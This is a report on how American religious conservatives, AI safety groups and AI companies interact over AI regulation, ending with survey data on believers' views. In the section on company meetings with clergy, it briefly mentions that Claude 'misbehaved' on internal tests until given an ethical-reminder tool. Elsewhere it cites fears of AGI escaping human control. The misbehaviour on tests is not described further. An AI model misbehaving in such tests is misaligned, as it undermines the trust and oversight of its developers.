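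Work is the hardest subject for conservative critics of AI. Nicastro finds them especially vague about it because it raises uncomfortable questions for Republicans. The usual ways to help displaced workers are stronger unions, higher public spending and limits on what employers may automate, all of which conservatives have opposed for decades. Chatbots for children are a much easier subject, since few conservatives think a company has a right to sell a child whatever it likes.

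### Three camps on the right

Nicastro sorts the American right into three camps. Sceptics tend to come from its "more religious and populist corners". They worry about jobs, families, local communities and the power of a small elite, and they propose measures including limits on data centres and on children's access to chatbots. Christian social thought has influenced many of them, and they liked Leo XIV's encyclical. Techno-optimists, the smallest camp, want rapid development, few rules and federal preemption of state laws. They have the most money and hold the most powerful positions in the administration.

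The largest camp, which includes most elected Republicans, falls between the optimists and the sceptics. Its members favour business and growth but will make small concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for electricity. The American Conservative reports that they side with the optimists more often than not. Sceptics can be numerous and still lose because they have to win over politicians who don't care much about AI and normally vote against regulation.

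The article is one journalist's analysis, and Nicastro calls the camps broad tendencies. Both camps include religious Republicans, so the division is not between religious and secular members of the party. The three politicians he names as sceptics are Senator Josh Hawley, an evangelical Presbyterian; Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Catholic; and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, a Latter-day Saint. His example of a moderate is Senator Ted Cruz, a Southern Baptist who led the attempt to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz's church teaches the same doctrine of the image of God that other Baptists cite when they ask for regulation.

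Other conservative writers describe a broken partnership. *The right's looming war over AI*, published in the evangelical magazine WORLD in September 2025, described the rift between the "tech right" and social conservatives as a "gaping chasm". Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, declared the alliance dead. He thinks the two sides shared a real interest in shrinking the federal bureaucracy, which the Department of Government Efficiency was supposed to serve, but that the technology industry's priorities now come first. On his account, social conservatives mainly discovered how little influence they had in the partnership, rather than changing their minds about technology.

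Labels can be unreliable here. Brad Littlejohn advises the Alliance for a Better Future, which Nicastro describes as a socially conservative AI policy group. He told Nicastro that social conservatives and populists were never going to greet the AI revolution "with open arms", and likened unconstrained development to a runaway train. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) describes the Alliance as "pro-AI" and allied with the technology investors who want preemption. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a group can want strict rules for children's chatbots and few rules for everything else. This would suit many Republicans, but it would do little about a system that escaped its developers' control.

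### Positions of individual organisations

The ERLC, the Southern Baptists' policy arm, has asked Congress to act on AI. After the convention's 2023 resolution, the ERLC's president wrote to members of Congress that it was "essential for lawmakers to proactively assess and develop policy solutions" and reminded them that the denomination has more than 13 million members (ERLC 2024). Both the letter and the resolution are compatible with either one national law or many state laws. The ERLC's only requests about jobs are the general ones in its 2019 statement.

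The National Association of Evangelicals is more specific about preemption. In its statement *Faith leaders oppose federal moratorium on artificial intelligence*, it asked lawmakers to reject the 2025 moratorium and any "future efforts" to limit states' power to regulate AI. Read strictly, that would rule out even a good national law that stopped states from going further. The association is less closely tied to the Republican Party than most groups on the religious right, so its position is weaker evidence of a split inside Trump's coalition.

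Liberty Counsel is better evidence because its founder, Mat Staver, signed the November 2025 letter against preemption. By signing, he endorsed its request to protect workers from opaque algorithms, which is unusual for the head of a conservative legal group. His signature does not show what he thinks about superintelligence.

The Institute for Family Studies sponsors the network behind the statement against AI personhood. Its website also carries *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a press account of the New Orleans meeting that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Church leaders and conservative academics met there with union representatives. Carrying the article suggests that the institute thinks its readers should know about the alliance, though it doesn't amount to endorsing the declaration.

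Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation, joined a letter in August 2026 urging protections for AI against China, according to a headline linked in *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Heritage works closely with religious conservatives on abortion and the family but is not itself a religious body. Its concern here is a foreign rival, so it could support strict security at AI companies without wanting to limit what they build.

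These organisations therefore can't be divided into supporters and opponents of deregulation as a whole. A senator could satisfy Heritage Action on China and the Institute for Family Studies on personhood and still vote for preemption, which the evangelical association opposes. None of the positions includes a detailed plan for people who lose their jobs.

### Whether AI will disfavour Christian belief

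Some religious conservatives fear that AI will harm believers in particular. Picciotti-Bayer (2026), in *What happens when AI starts targeting Christians?*, complains that legislatures are hurrying to regulate AI while religious liberty "remains largely unnamed". People who share this fear may have different threats in mind, and those threats require different policies.

One threat is a hostile government. The US Catholic bishops warned in October 2026 that AI could expand surveillance and persecution of religious groups, as EWTN News' *Ahead of Religious Freedom Day, U.S. bishops call for ethical AI* (2026) reported. Police could use cameras outside a church and facial recognition software to list everyone who attends. The obvious protection is to limit what the state may do with AI. A libertarian who opposes regulating companies would welcome that, but would have to decide whether American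 companies may sell such software to governments that persecute Christians.

The companies are another threat. A chatbot might describe the traditional Christian view of marriage as bigotry, or refuse to help a pastor write a sermon about it. The First Amendment would not help the pastor, because it restrains the government, not private companies. He could ask for a law requiring AI to treat religious views fairly, but officials would then decide what counts as fair, and the next administration might decide differently. Or he could ask the government to keep out, so that Christians can build their own chatbots. That works if several companies compete, but much less well if schools, employers and search engines all rely on the same two or three models.

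In July 2025, Trump tried a limited version of the first remedy by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not restrict what companies sell to anyone else, but it shows that an administration opposed to AI regulation will use its power over AI companies when it objects to their opinions.

The rules themselves are a third possible threat. If a Baptist school used AI to sort applications for a teaching post and preferred Baptists, a rejected applicant might have tried to challenge the school under a law like Colorado's original one on discrimination by software. But if a bank's software marked a pro-life charity as a high-risk customer and closed its account, the charity would want a right to an explanation and an appeal, which is the kind of protection that laws like Colorado's aim to provide. Conservatives who think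 only of the school will therefore want fewer rules than those who think only of the charity.

Legislators can address much of the threat to the school with an exemption. Federal employment law already lets religious organisations prefer members of their own faith, and an AI law could do the same. The threat is therefore a good reason to read each bill carefully, but it doesn't justify opposing all of them.

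Preemption also divides people with this concern. A Christian in Texas may want one federal law so that California can't shape the chatbot her children use. But if people hostile to her beliefs wrote that law, it would apply in Texas too, and preemption would stop the Texas legislature from correcting it. The Patriot Post (2026) treats the whole dispute as "a battle over authority", meaning control of information and of the systems that increasingly shape banking, employment and education. That description is useful because it covers both governments and companies, but it does not help a legislator decide which to restrain first.

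### Trump's attack on guardrails in September 2026

Trump forced the issue on 14 September 2026, two days or so after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development. He wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, Mitchell reported. In further posts he called AI risk a hoax, which he blamed on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", according to Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*

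Trump is partly right about the government's existing powers. It can prosecute a company for fraud, and his administration has put export controls on some models it considers dangerous. But prosecution usually follows the harm, while a safeguard is supposed to protect people even when someone makes a mistake. His argument should also worry his supporters, because a president's judgement protects people only while he is in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and conservatives who trust him with this power may not trust his successor. Christians who believe that everyone is sinful have a further reason to prefer a rule to one man's discretion.

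Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was the most prominent religious conservative to respond. He is a Southern Baptist and a former trustee of the ERLC. The night before Trump's post, he had written that "we all have a sense of urgency to create guardrails", provided they preserved innovation and America's lead over China. Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, reports that Johnson repeated this to journalists on the Monday and added that legislatures tend to create red tape. He did not call the danger a hoax, but he did not propose a bill. Democrats wanted him to keep the House in session to work on AI instead of letting members leave that Thursday for the rest of the month.

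Other Republicans made less effort to satisfy both sides. The Republicans on the House Science Committee echoed Trump and publicised their investigation into possible foreign influence behind opposition to data centres. Boudreaux names only Hawley and Representative Chip Roy of Texas as Republicans who had urged caution about the speed of AI, and finds that most of their colleagues worried more about overregulation. Vance, a Catholic, was milder than Trump. Moments before Trump's post, he told reporters that the best way to regulate AI would be "a consensus between both Congress and the administration".

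Outside Congress, Nicastro mocked the posts and accused the White House of settling on beating China as its "master rationale". He also noted that it had found a domestic enemy in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much AI safety work. Blaming the movement lets the White House dismiss a warning because of who funded it, even when the warning comes from a Baptist with no connection to effective altruism.

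Christian media covered warnings about AI as well as the president's view. The broadcaster CBN ran Aaron's report under a headline about Trump pushing back against "AI alarmism", but it had also reported the executives' warnings. Russell Moore took those warnings seriously in Christianity Today. The Catholic bishops who visited the Capitol two days after Trump's post asked for guardrails on AI, but they had come mainly for a children's safety bill and were not really replying to him.

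### Amy Kremer and Humans First

Amy Kremer leads the most visible conservative campaign for AI regulation. She was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the populist movement of 2009, and later founded groups supporting Trump. She helped to organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but did not take part in the attack itself. Since April 2026 she has chaired Humans First, which she hopes will persuade Trump to change course on AI. "I know the president can be moved on issues," she says in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

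Humans First organised the May 2026 letter asking Trump to issue an executive order requiring government testing and approval of the most powerful models. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that around three dozen of the 60 or so signers, possibly more than half, were church leaders. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from letting the government approve models.

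The letter's published arguments are mostly secular. The signers compare AI to nuclear systems and aviation, warn about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and object to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Kremer's reasons are mostly about families and power. She told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to kill themselves. *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes her agenda as "family-first". Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) quotes her as saying of the technology billionaires around Trump that "all they care about is power and control and money".

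Joe Allen, who helped start Humans First, makes a more religious argument. He used to work on Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, and he told Transformer that transhumanism should worry Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. But Allen left Humans First when it became openly conservative. He adapts his case to his audience. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that at a debate in Dallas in September 2026, he called a data centre an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants". That argument appeals to people who want fewer immigrants, whether or not they are religious.

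Many supporters of Humans First are religious, but most of its arguments are not. Its Florida director, Alice Rothbauer, once volunteered at a pro-life pregnancy centre, according to Spitfire News, and is also a local Republican official. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the group published an "America First AI Policy" calling for both measures. Neither demand comes from Christian teaching about AI, though church leaders can still support the campaign for religious reasons.

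Kremer's critics on the right say the campaign, Humans First, isn't really conservative. It began as a nonpartisan project of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit with ties to effective altruism, and had not repaid the centre's loan when Transformer spoke to her. Schmad (2026) reported in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats for its protests against data centres. Kremer says the group was already separate from the centre when she joined, and that she has taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire whose foundation funded the centre.

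The group's origins are a fair reason to ask who chose its policies, but they don't show whether those policies are good or whether its supporters are sincere. At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer interviewed both Democrats and Republicans, and hardly any of them knew much about Humans First. They had come because they didn't want a data centre nearby. Their anger seems real, but it is weak evidence of support for Kremer's letter, because moving the data centre to another county would satisfy many of them without making any AI model safer.

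### Whether the religious right has turned against the administration

Some leaders on the religious right have turned against the administration's AI policy. Staver opposed preemption after Trump had backed it, and the church leaders who signed Kremer's letter asked for something close to a licensing system. But most of these critics blame technology companies or Trump's advisers rather than Trump. Kremer says the industry has "built a moat around the White House", which implies that Trump would agree with her if she could reach him. Critics who think this way want to stay in the coalition and win the argument within it.

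Republican legislators have moved less. Nearly all House Republicans voted in May 2025 for the tax and spending bill that contained the ten-year moratorium, but the bill also contained most of Trump's domestic programme, so their votes don't prove that they supported the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove it is equally hard to interpret, since even Cruz joined the majority. In Utah, Republican leaders dropped a colleague's AI safety bill after the White House objected.

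The 2026 midterms provide no good evidence that religious conservatives punished Republicans over AI. White evangelicals stayed overwhelmingly Republican, and the fall in their approval of Trump could have many causes besides AI.

AI mattered in the election. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and counts 40 defeats for data centres in 41 local ballot measures. But the poll covers all voters and does not separate those who wanted more regulation from those who wanted less. A churchgoing Republican in Ohio could also vote against a data centre and for his Republican congressman on the same ballot.

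The results for individual candidates don't isolate the effect of AI either. The Alliance for a Better Future spent money on three Republican Senate candidates, in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost. Most Republicans backed by the AI safety network Public First lost too. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so Republicans were at a disadvantage whichever side of the AI debate had paid for the advertisements. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to the Democrats.

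Religious conservatives who oppose deregulating AI would be more likely to revolt in Republican primaries than in general elections, because in a primary they can vote against a supporter of deregulation without helping a Democrat. In Congress, a separate vote on preempting state AI laws would be more informative than any vote so far, because Republicans would have to choose between the president and the states without a tax bill to explain their choice.

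## How AI safety groups and AI companies work with religious leaders

Secular organisations helped to produce several religious statements on AI. A sceptic could therefore raise a similar objection to the one made by critics of Humans First, who accuse it of presenting a cause that other people designed as a conservative one. AI safety groups, which campaign to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, have organised meetings for clergy, funded their projects and promoted their letters. AI companies have asked clergy for advice, and at least one company sells AI tools to churches.

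### The steps behind a joint statement

Organising a public letter involves bringing people together, writing the text, finding signatories, putting it online and persuading journalists to cover it. A large religious body can do some of this itself. The NAE used its own website to promote the June 2025 letter on state AI laws. A pastor with 150 members and no press office is more likely to sign a letter that others have organised.

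The public evidence on four statements is uneven:

| Statement | Convening | Drafting | Recruiting signers | Hosting | Press work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | Unclear | Unknown | Open form online; unclear who approached the first signers | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute |
| Letter on state AI laws, November 2025 | Probably the Faith Family Technology Network | Probably members of the network | Probably members of the network | Americans for Responsible Innovation links to it | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
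| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | The institute wrote the preamble; the rest is unclear | The institute invited the participants; the public can also sign | Its own website | Future of Life Institute |
| Letter on autonomous weapons, April 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Unknown | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Axios received it first |

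Drafting joint statements is probably the most important step and the one with the least evidence. People who join late can usually only accept or reject the text, so whoever writes the first version strongly influences what everyone else appears to believe.

### The Future of Life Institute and the letter to Trump

The Future of Life Institute helped publicise the May 2025 letter. Time reported that the institute's representatives shared it with journalists. According to *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the institute's page for its religious programme, Johnnie Moore launched the letter at a conference at the Catholic University of America in Washington. He appeared there on a panel with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Suhail Khan, who advises Microsoft on religious freedom. Will Jones, who leads the institute's work with religions, moderated the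 panel.

The Future of Life Institute was less open about its role. On its page with the letter, it does not name a drafter or explain why an AI safety group is hosting it. Its newsletter *One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!* (2025), sent to more than 44,000 subscribers, presented the letter as the work of "a coalition of prominent Christian leaders" and did not mention the institute's help. Moore founded a public relations firm, so he presumably could have handled the publicity without the institute.

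The letter's wording offers some evidence of who influenced it. In October 2024, seven months before the letter, Tegmark told a Vatican forum that the Church should draw a clear line between AI tools that help humanity and an AGI "to which we could lose control". The letter's best-known sentence makes the same distinction. But the signers also insist that America must win the AI race and say they do not want AI to slow down, whereas the institute blames the race for most of what is going wrong. If its staff had written the letter alone, they would probably have left those passages out, unless they thought the passages were needed to keep Trump reading. Some kind of collaboration seems the most likely explanation, but that is a guess.

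### What the institute's religious programme does

The programme's stated aim is to help religious groups "voice their faith-specific concerns and hopes" about AI and to work with them against AI's harms. The institute argues that about 84% of people worldwide follow a traditional religion, but most of those making the important decisions about AI don't. That is a good reason to involve religious leaders whatever their views. But the institute also aims to steer technology away from extreme risks, which gives it more reason to involve leaders who share that goal.

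The institute's staff have hosted or joined meetings in several countries. In Abuja in November 2024, Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that religious leaders should take the lead in guiding the country's approach to AI. In Nairobi in July 2025, 25 African bishops and archbishops discussed AI over two days. At the Vatican that September, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti led a working group that included Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. In an appeal addressed to Leo XIV, the group called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The next month, Benanti signed the institute's own statement calling for a prohibition.

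The institute also gives money. In Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, it offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to $1.5 million in total, with a deadline of February 2026. The winners include:

- The Gospel Coalition, which will cover AI in a podcast, at a women's conference and in training for ministry leaders;
- New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, for an event in Washington uniting Catholics against "inhuman powerful AI";
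- a project at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, to teach pastors about the dangers of AI companions;
- a network of about 350 churches from more than 120 countries, which will draw up red lines for AI;
- a coalition of Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, which will write a declaration of Islamic principles.

Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying or political candidates, and they must propose "red lines", uses of AI that they consider completely unacceptable. The institute says each group can choose its own, but it offers the May 2025 letter's sentence about uncontrollable machines as an example and refers applicants to its own position on AI "to assess alignment". A seminary that expected superintelligence to be a blessing could apply, but it might well be turned down.

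This kind of funding changes which religious views the public hears without changing the views themselves. Suppose ten churches have thought about AI, three want to stop superintelligence, and only those three get a grant for a conference. Each of the three is sincere, but a journalist who attends all the conferences will conclude that churches are united. The May 2025 letter has also become a model for later texts, so they may resemble it for reasons other than independent agreement.

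### The New Orleans meeting

The Future of Life Institute's largest attempt at coalition-building was the meeting behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to an account published by the Institute for Family Studies, the roughly 90 guests, including church leaders, learned who else had been invited only when they walked into the room. The preamble of the Future of Life Institute's agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), is labeled "written by The Future of Life Institute", and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opens with the same text.

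Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, describes sessions on power, dignity and privacy in which the guests were supposed to identify principles and finish with a declaration. She reports that religious communities were seen at the meeting as essential partners because people trust them, though many feel unprepared for the subject. The pastors may well have shaped the clauses on children and family, but the institute wrote the opening, which describes the problem as a "race to replace" human beings. Labelling the preamble was good practice, but someone who reads only the finished declaration will not see the label.

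### Who wrote and promoted the letters to Congress

Religious people seem to have started the November 2025 letter against blocking state AI laws, and a secular group seems to have promoted it afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that campaigned against the moratorium, announced the letter in a press release by MacKenzie, who credits the Word & Wisdom coalition with leading it. Chow reports that members of the Faith Family Technology Network "wrote and circulated" faith leaders' letters against preemption, probably including this one. Michael Toscano, a Catholic who works at the Institute for Family Studies, runs the network with Brad Littlejohn. Its members also contacted the team behind Steve Bannon's *War Room* and helped shape Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions.

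The press release also cites a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, in which Americans opposed putting preemption in the defence bill by three to one. The poll may be accurate, but a congressional aide could mistake it and the letter for independent signs of public opinion. Toscano works for the institute and helps to run the network that probably wrote the letter.

Americans for Responsible Innovation was more involved in the April 2026 letter on autonomous weapons. Institute for Family Studies' *Faith leaders* (2026) describes the religious leaders as "organized by" the group, and Axios (2026) received the letter before other outlets. Of the twenty signers listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one works for the Future of Life Institute and four lead organisations whose projects the institute has supported: Faith Matters, Organized Intelligence and the Buddhism & AI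 Initiative, which has two signers. Only the institute employee's job title reveals the connection, so a senator could easily think that Latter-day Saints and Buddhists had reached the same conclusion separately.

These projects disclose their funding. Faith Matters' *Organized Intelligence* says that the institute supports the initiative, and Scammell says the same about his own in *The Buddhism & AI Initiative*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* also discloses the funding of a third project. But when people from these projects sign something elsewhere, that information doesn't appear there.

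The people organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation did more than repeat its request. Meredith Gardner of Mormon Women for Ethical Government said that requiring a person to approve each strike was not enough, and that the work had to start earlier, with peacemaking. Her answer suggests that the campaign wanted more than endorsements of its policy.

### Why AI safety groups want clergy

MacKenzie told Chow that religious leaders can influence some members of Congress, especially on the right, because those members "are really guided by their faith." AI safety groups also have trouble interesting the public in their main concern, existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, found that people ranked this risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. Clergy already talk to their congregations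 about work and family every week.

Another group, the Alliance for Secure AI, reasons the same way in a draft web page, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*. The group says pastors speak weekly to "communities that lawmakers rarely reach", and offers them sermon starters and an eight-week study course. The draft names as a founding voice Michael Grayston, a pastor in Austin who led a discussion of AI at his church in November 2025 because he feared that lonely teenagers would confide in chatbots instead of people. The coalition's reach is still small. Fifty-nine people had registered for its first online meeting, according to the Alliance's *Virtual Convening*.

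People who join over one concern should not be counted as supporters on another, though it is tempting to do so. A pastor who joins because of what happened to a teenager in his youth group has not endorsed a ban on superintelligence. The draft also lets pastors join as "private signatories", which protects those whose congregations would object but prevents outsiders from checking the total.

### Public First Action and the Alliance for a Better Future

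Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) writes in *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* that the project aims to win support for safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. According to the Washington Examiner, it began with more than $7 million in advertising and featured four members of Congress: Hawley, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody and Byron Donalds. The project does not seem to have a religious component, though many of the voters it targets go to church.

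Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A quarter of that came from Anthropic. Nonprofits of this type don't have to name their donors, so the public cannot trace who paid for the conservative project in particular. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. The Future of Life Institute's religious grants total less than 1% of that amount.

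The Alliance for a Better Future has closer ties to religious conservatives. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) lists the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies and the Heritage Foundation among its members, and reports that it planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying and advertising. Littlejohn advises the alliance and helps lead the network that wrote letters for clergy. Much of the conservative religious work on AI therefore depends on a few people who each hold several roles, so counting organisations overstates how many people are doing it independently.

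### Christopher Olah at the Vatican

When Leo XIV presented his encyclical on 25 May 2026, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the panel with him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) reports that critics thought the Vatican was tacitly endorsing the company. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, said he had no doubt that leading AI companies "would love to co-opt religious communities". Carozza chairs the board that reviews content decisions at Meta, so he knows how technology companies use outside advisers but also has a tie to a competitor of Anthropic. Andrea Ciucci of the Pontifical Academy for Life replied that people who create a technology share responsibility for it. "So we need to talk to them," he said.

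The Church invited Olah, and in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) thanks him for accepting. Olah used the occasion partly to criticise his own industry, saying that AI companies have incentives that can "sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", as quoted by Wagman (2026) in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*. Such an admission can help a company's reputation, but it is also useful for regulators to quote.

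The encyclical says that programmers build a framework on which AI "grows", a word Anthropic also uses. The newspaper sees this as a sign of the company's influence. It probably is, though the description is accurate and a pope has to rely on others to learn how AI works. It would be more worrying if his policies followed the company's interests, but his complaints about the power of a few technology firms plainly apply to Anthropic. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that Leo said he had also listened to parents and teachers.

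Campaigners also tried to influence Pope Leo. The Verge's *The race to AGI-pill the pope* describes how the researcher John-Clark Levin assembled about three dozen academics, policy researchers and priests to persuade the Vatican to take AGI more seriously. Despite this effort and the appeal from Benanti's working group, the encyclical says almost nothing about superintelligence. Leo seems to have listened to the experts and then written about the problems he considered most important.

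### Company meetings with clergy

Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to a two-day summit in late March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* reports that they discussed how Claude should respond to grieving users and whether an AI could be a "child of God". According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University said some guests had wondered whether the company wanted political allies, but he found the staff "very sincere".

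The suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude at the time, and the Catholic theologian Charles Camosy co-wrote a legal brief supporting the company. But a company may sincerely want advice about grief and also welcome support from clergy when the government attacks it.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's talks with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. A session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation led Anthropic's researchers to give Claude a tool that returns a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude then misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though the researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. This result concerns Claude's behavior and doesn't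 address whether Anthropic should build a more powerful Claude.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) describes the "Faith-AI Covenant", a roundtable in New York where Anthropic and OpenAI met Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Latter-day Saint and other representatives. It quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who criticizes such efforts in general and wants to ask first "whether we want to be building these things at all". Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helps to lead the initiative, said that regulation can't keep up and hopes for shared norms that companies will follow. Such norms would suit a company that wanted to avoid binding rules.

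That motive fits Anthropic less well than some of its rivals, since Trump's allies accuse Anthropic of lobbying for too much regulation. The company could still benefit if Christians came to see resistance to AI as a lack of courage. In August 2026 Chloe Lubinski, a spiritual director at Anthropic, took part in a summit of four mainline denominations in Nashville. Deseret News' *How should Christians think about AI* (2026) reports that the group in her session considered how Christians could meet AI with courage and faith instead of fear. Someone who wants to halt AI development might fairly object to that framing.

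Gloo, a Nasdaq-listed company in Colorado, has the most direct financial interest of all. It sells software and AI tools to churches and religious charities, runs an annual hackathon, and publishes a benchmark of how well AI models contribute to human well-being. Steele Billings, the president of its AI business, says in Christian Daily International's *Christians are 'called to shape' AI toward human flourishing* that Christians "are called to shape" the technology. He may well believe this, but Gloo could also sell more tools to churches that agree with him.

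### Whether outsiders are using the clergy

Religious leaders also benefit from these arrangements, which give them expert briefings, money, press coverage and a hearing from people who build AI. The Catholic Church, whose authority has been damaged by sexual abuse scandals, gets a subject on which people around the world want its opinion. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, sees both earnest questioning and "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach, and the same could be said of the institute's own outreach.

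The strongest evidence against the charge is that religious concern about what AI means for human dignity and work came first. Southern Baptists led the evangelical statement of principles in 2019 and adopted their own resolution in 2023, while the earliest posts and events that the institute lists for its religious programme date from 2024. Russell Moore said in 2019 that it was "critical that the church be proactive in understanding AI", Christianity Today reported.

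The early texts don't call for a halt to building superintelligence, and the lead drafter of the 2019 statement did not consider AGI pressing. American evangelical leaders did call for a halt in the letter that the Future of Life Institute promoted, in the institute's own statement, and in a joint declaration in Rome that another group, the American Security Foundation, organized. In November 2026, Southern Baptists in Alabama asked for patience and testing in AI development, but not for a prohibition. Clergy seem to have brought their own moral concerns but taken the specific demand for a halt from campaigners.

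The clergy can still be expressing their own views. Most people learn about technical dangers from someone who is already worried about them, and senators regularly sign letters that their staff wrote. A better test of conviction is whether signers keep defending the position when it is inconvenient or when nobody has organised the effort. Johnnie Moore has supported tougher demands than his first letter made, despite his ties to Trump. Walter Kim (2026) explained why he had joined the Rome declaration in a newspaper column, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*. For most of the other signers, the public has only a name and a job title.

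### What the organisers could disclose

A few facts, printed under each statement, would answer most of the questions about who did what:

- who wrote the first draft, and who could change it;
- who first approached whom, and when;
- who paid for meetings, travel and publicity;
- which signers work for the organiser or have received its money;
- for company meetings, what the guests received, whether they had to keep anything confidential, and which of their suggestions the company adopted.

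Medical journals ask for similar information from researchers who test drugs, and few doctors are insulted by it. For the letter to Trump, the drafts and early emails would be enough. If Moore brought the institute a finished text and asked for help with reporters, the charge of borrowed authority would fail. If the institute wrote the sentence about uncontrollable machines and then looked for pastors to sign it, the letter would still show what the pastors were willing to endorse but be much weaker evidence that evangelical leaders had reached that view on their own.

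## What surveys show about religious believers' views

Most religious Americans view AI negatively, as do most other Americans, and religion seems to make little difference. Pollsters have often asked about general concern and have sometimes reported evangelicals' answers separately. Far less is known about whether evangelicals fear a catastrophe, expect AI to destroy jobs or want the government to regulate it. People's answers to one of these questions don't reliably predict their answers to the others. For example, a mother may think AI is bad for society because of her son's chatbot, but still believe it will never kill anyone or take her job.

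### General concern

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Party made almost no difference in Pew's survey a year earlier, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned.

The best figures by religion come from Marquette Law School (2026), which interviewed 982 adults from a national probability panel on 8–16 April 2026. It asked whether the development of AI is a good thing or a bad thing for society, with no middle option, and 70% chose "bad". Marquette's detailed tables give these results:

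| Group | People | AI is bad for society | Costs of data centres outweigh benefits | Used ChatGPT in past month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born-again Protestants | 250 | 74% | 67% | 41% |
| Mainline Protestants | 177 | 70% | 70% | 41% |
| Catholics | 170 | 65% | 63% | 39% |
| Other religions | 94 | 65% | 64% | 36% |
| No religion | 272 | 71% | 78% | 38% |

The data-centre figures are averages of two versions of the question, each of which went to half the sample.

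Born-again Protestants were three points more likely than people with no religion to call AI bad, but with groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven or eight points. By contrast, 35% of people who attend services more than once a week called AI a good thing, compared with 27% of those who never attend. That difference is also too small to rely on, because only 76 people attended that often.

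The survey's "born-again" category includes Protestants of every race. Fewer Black respondents than white respondents called AI bad (59% compared with 73%), so white evangelicals may be somewhat more negative than the table suggests.

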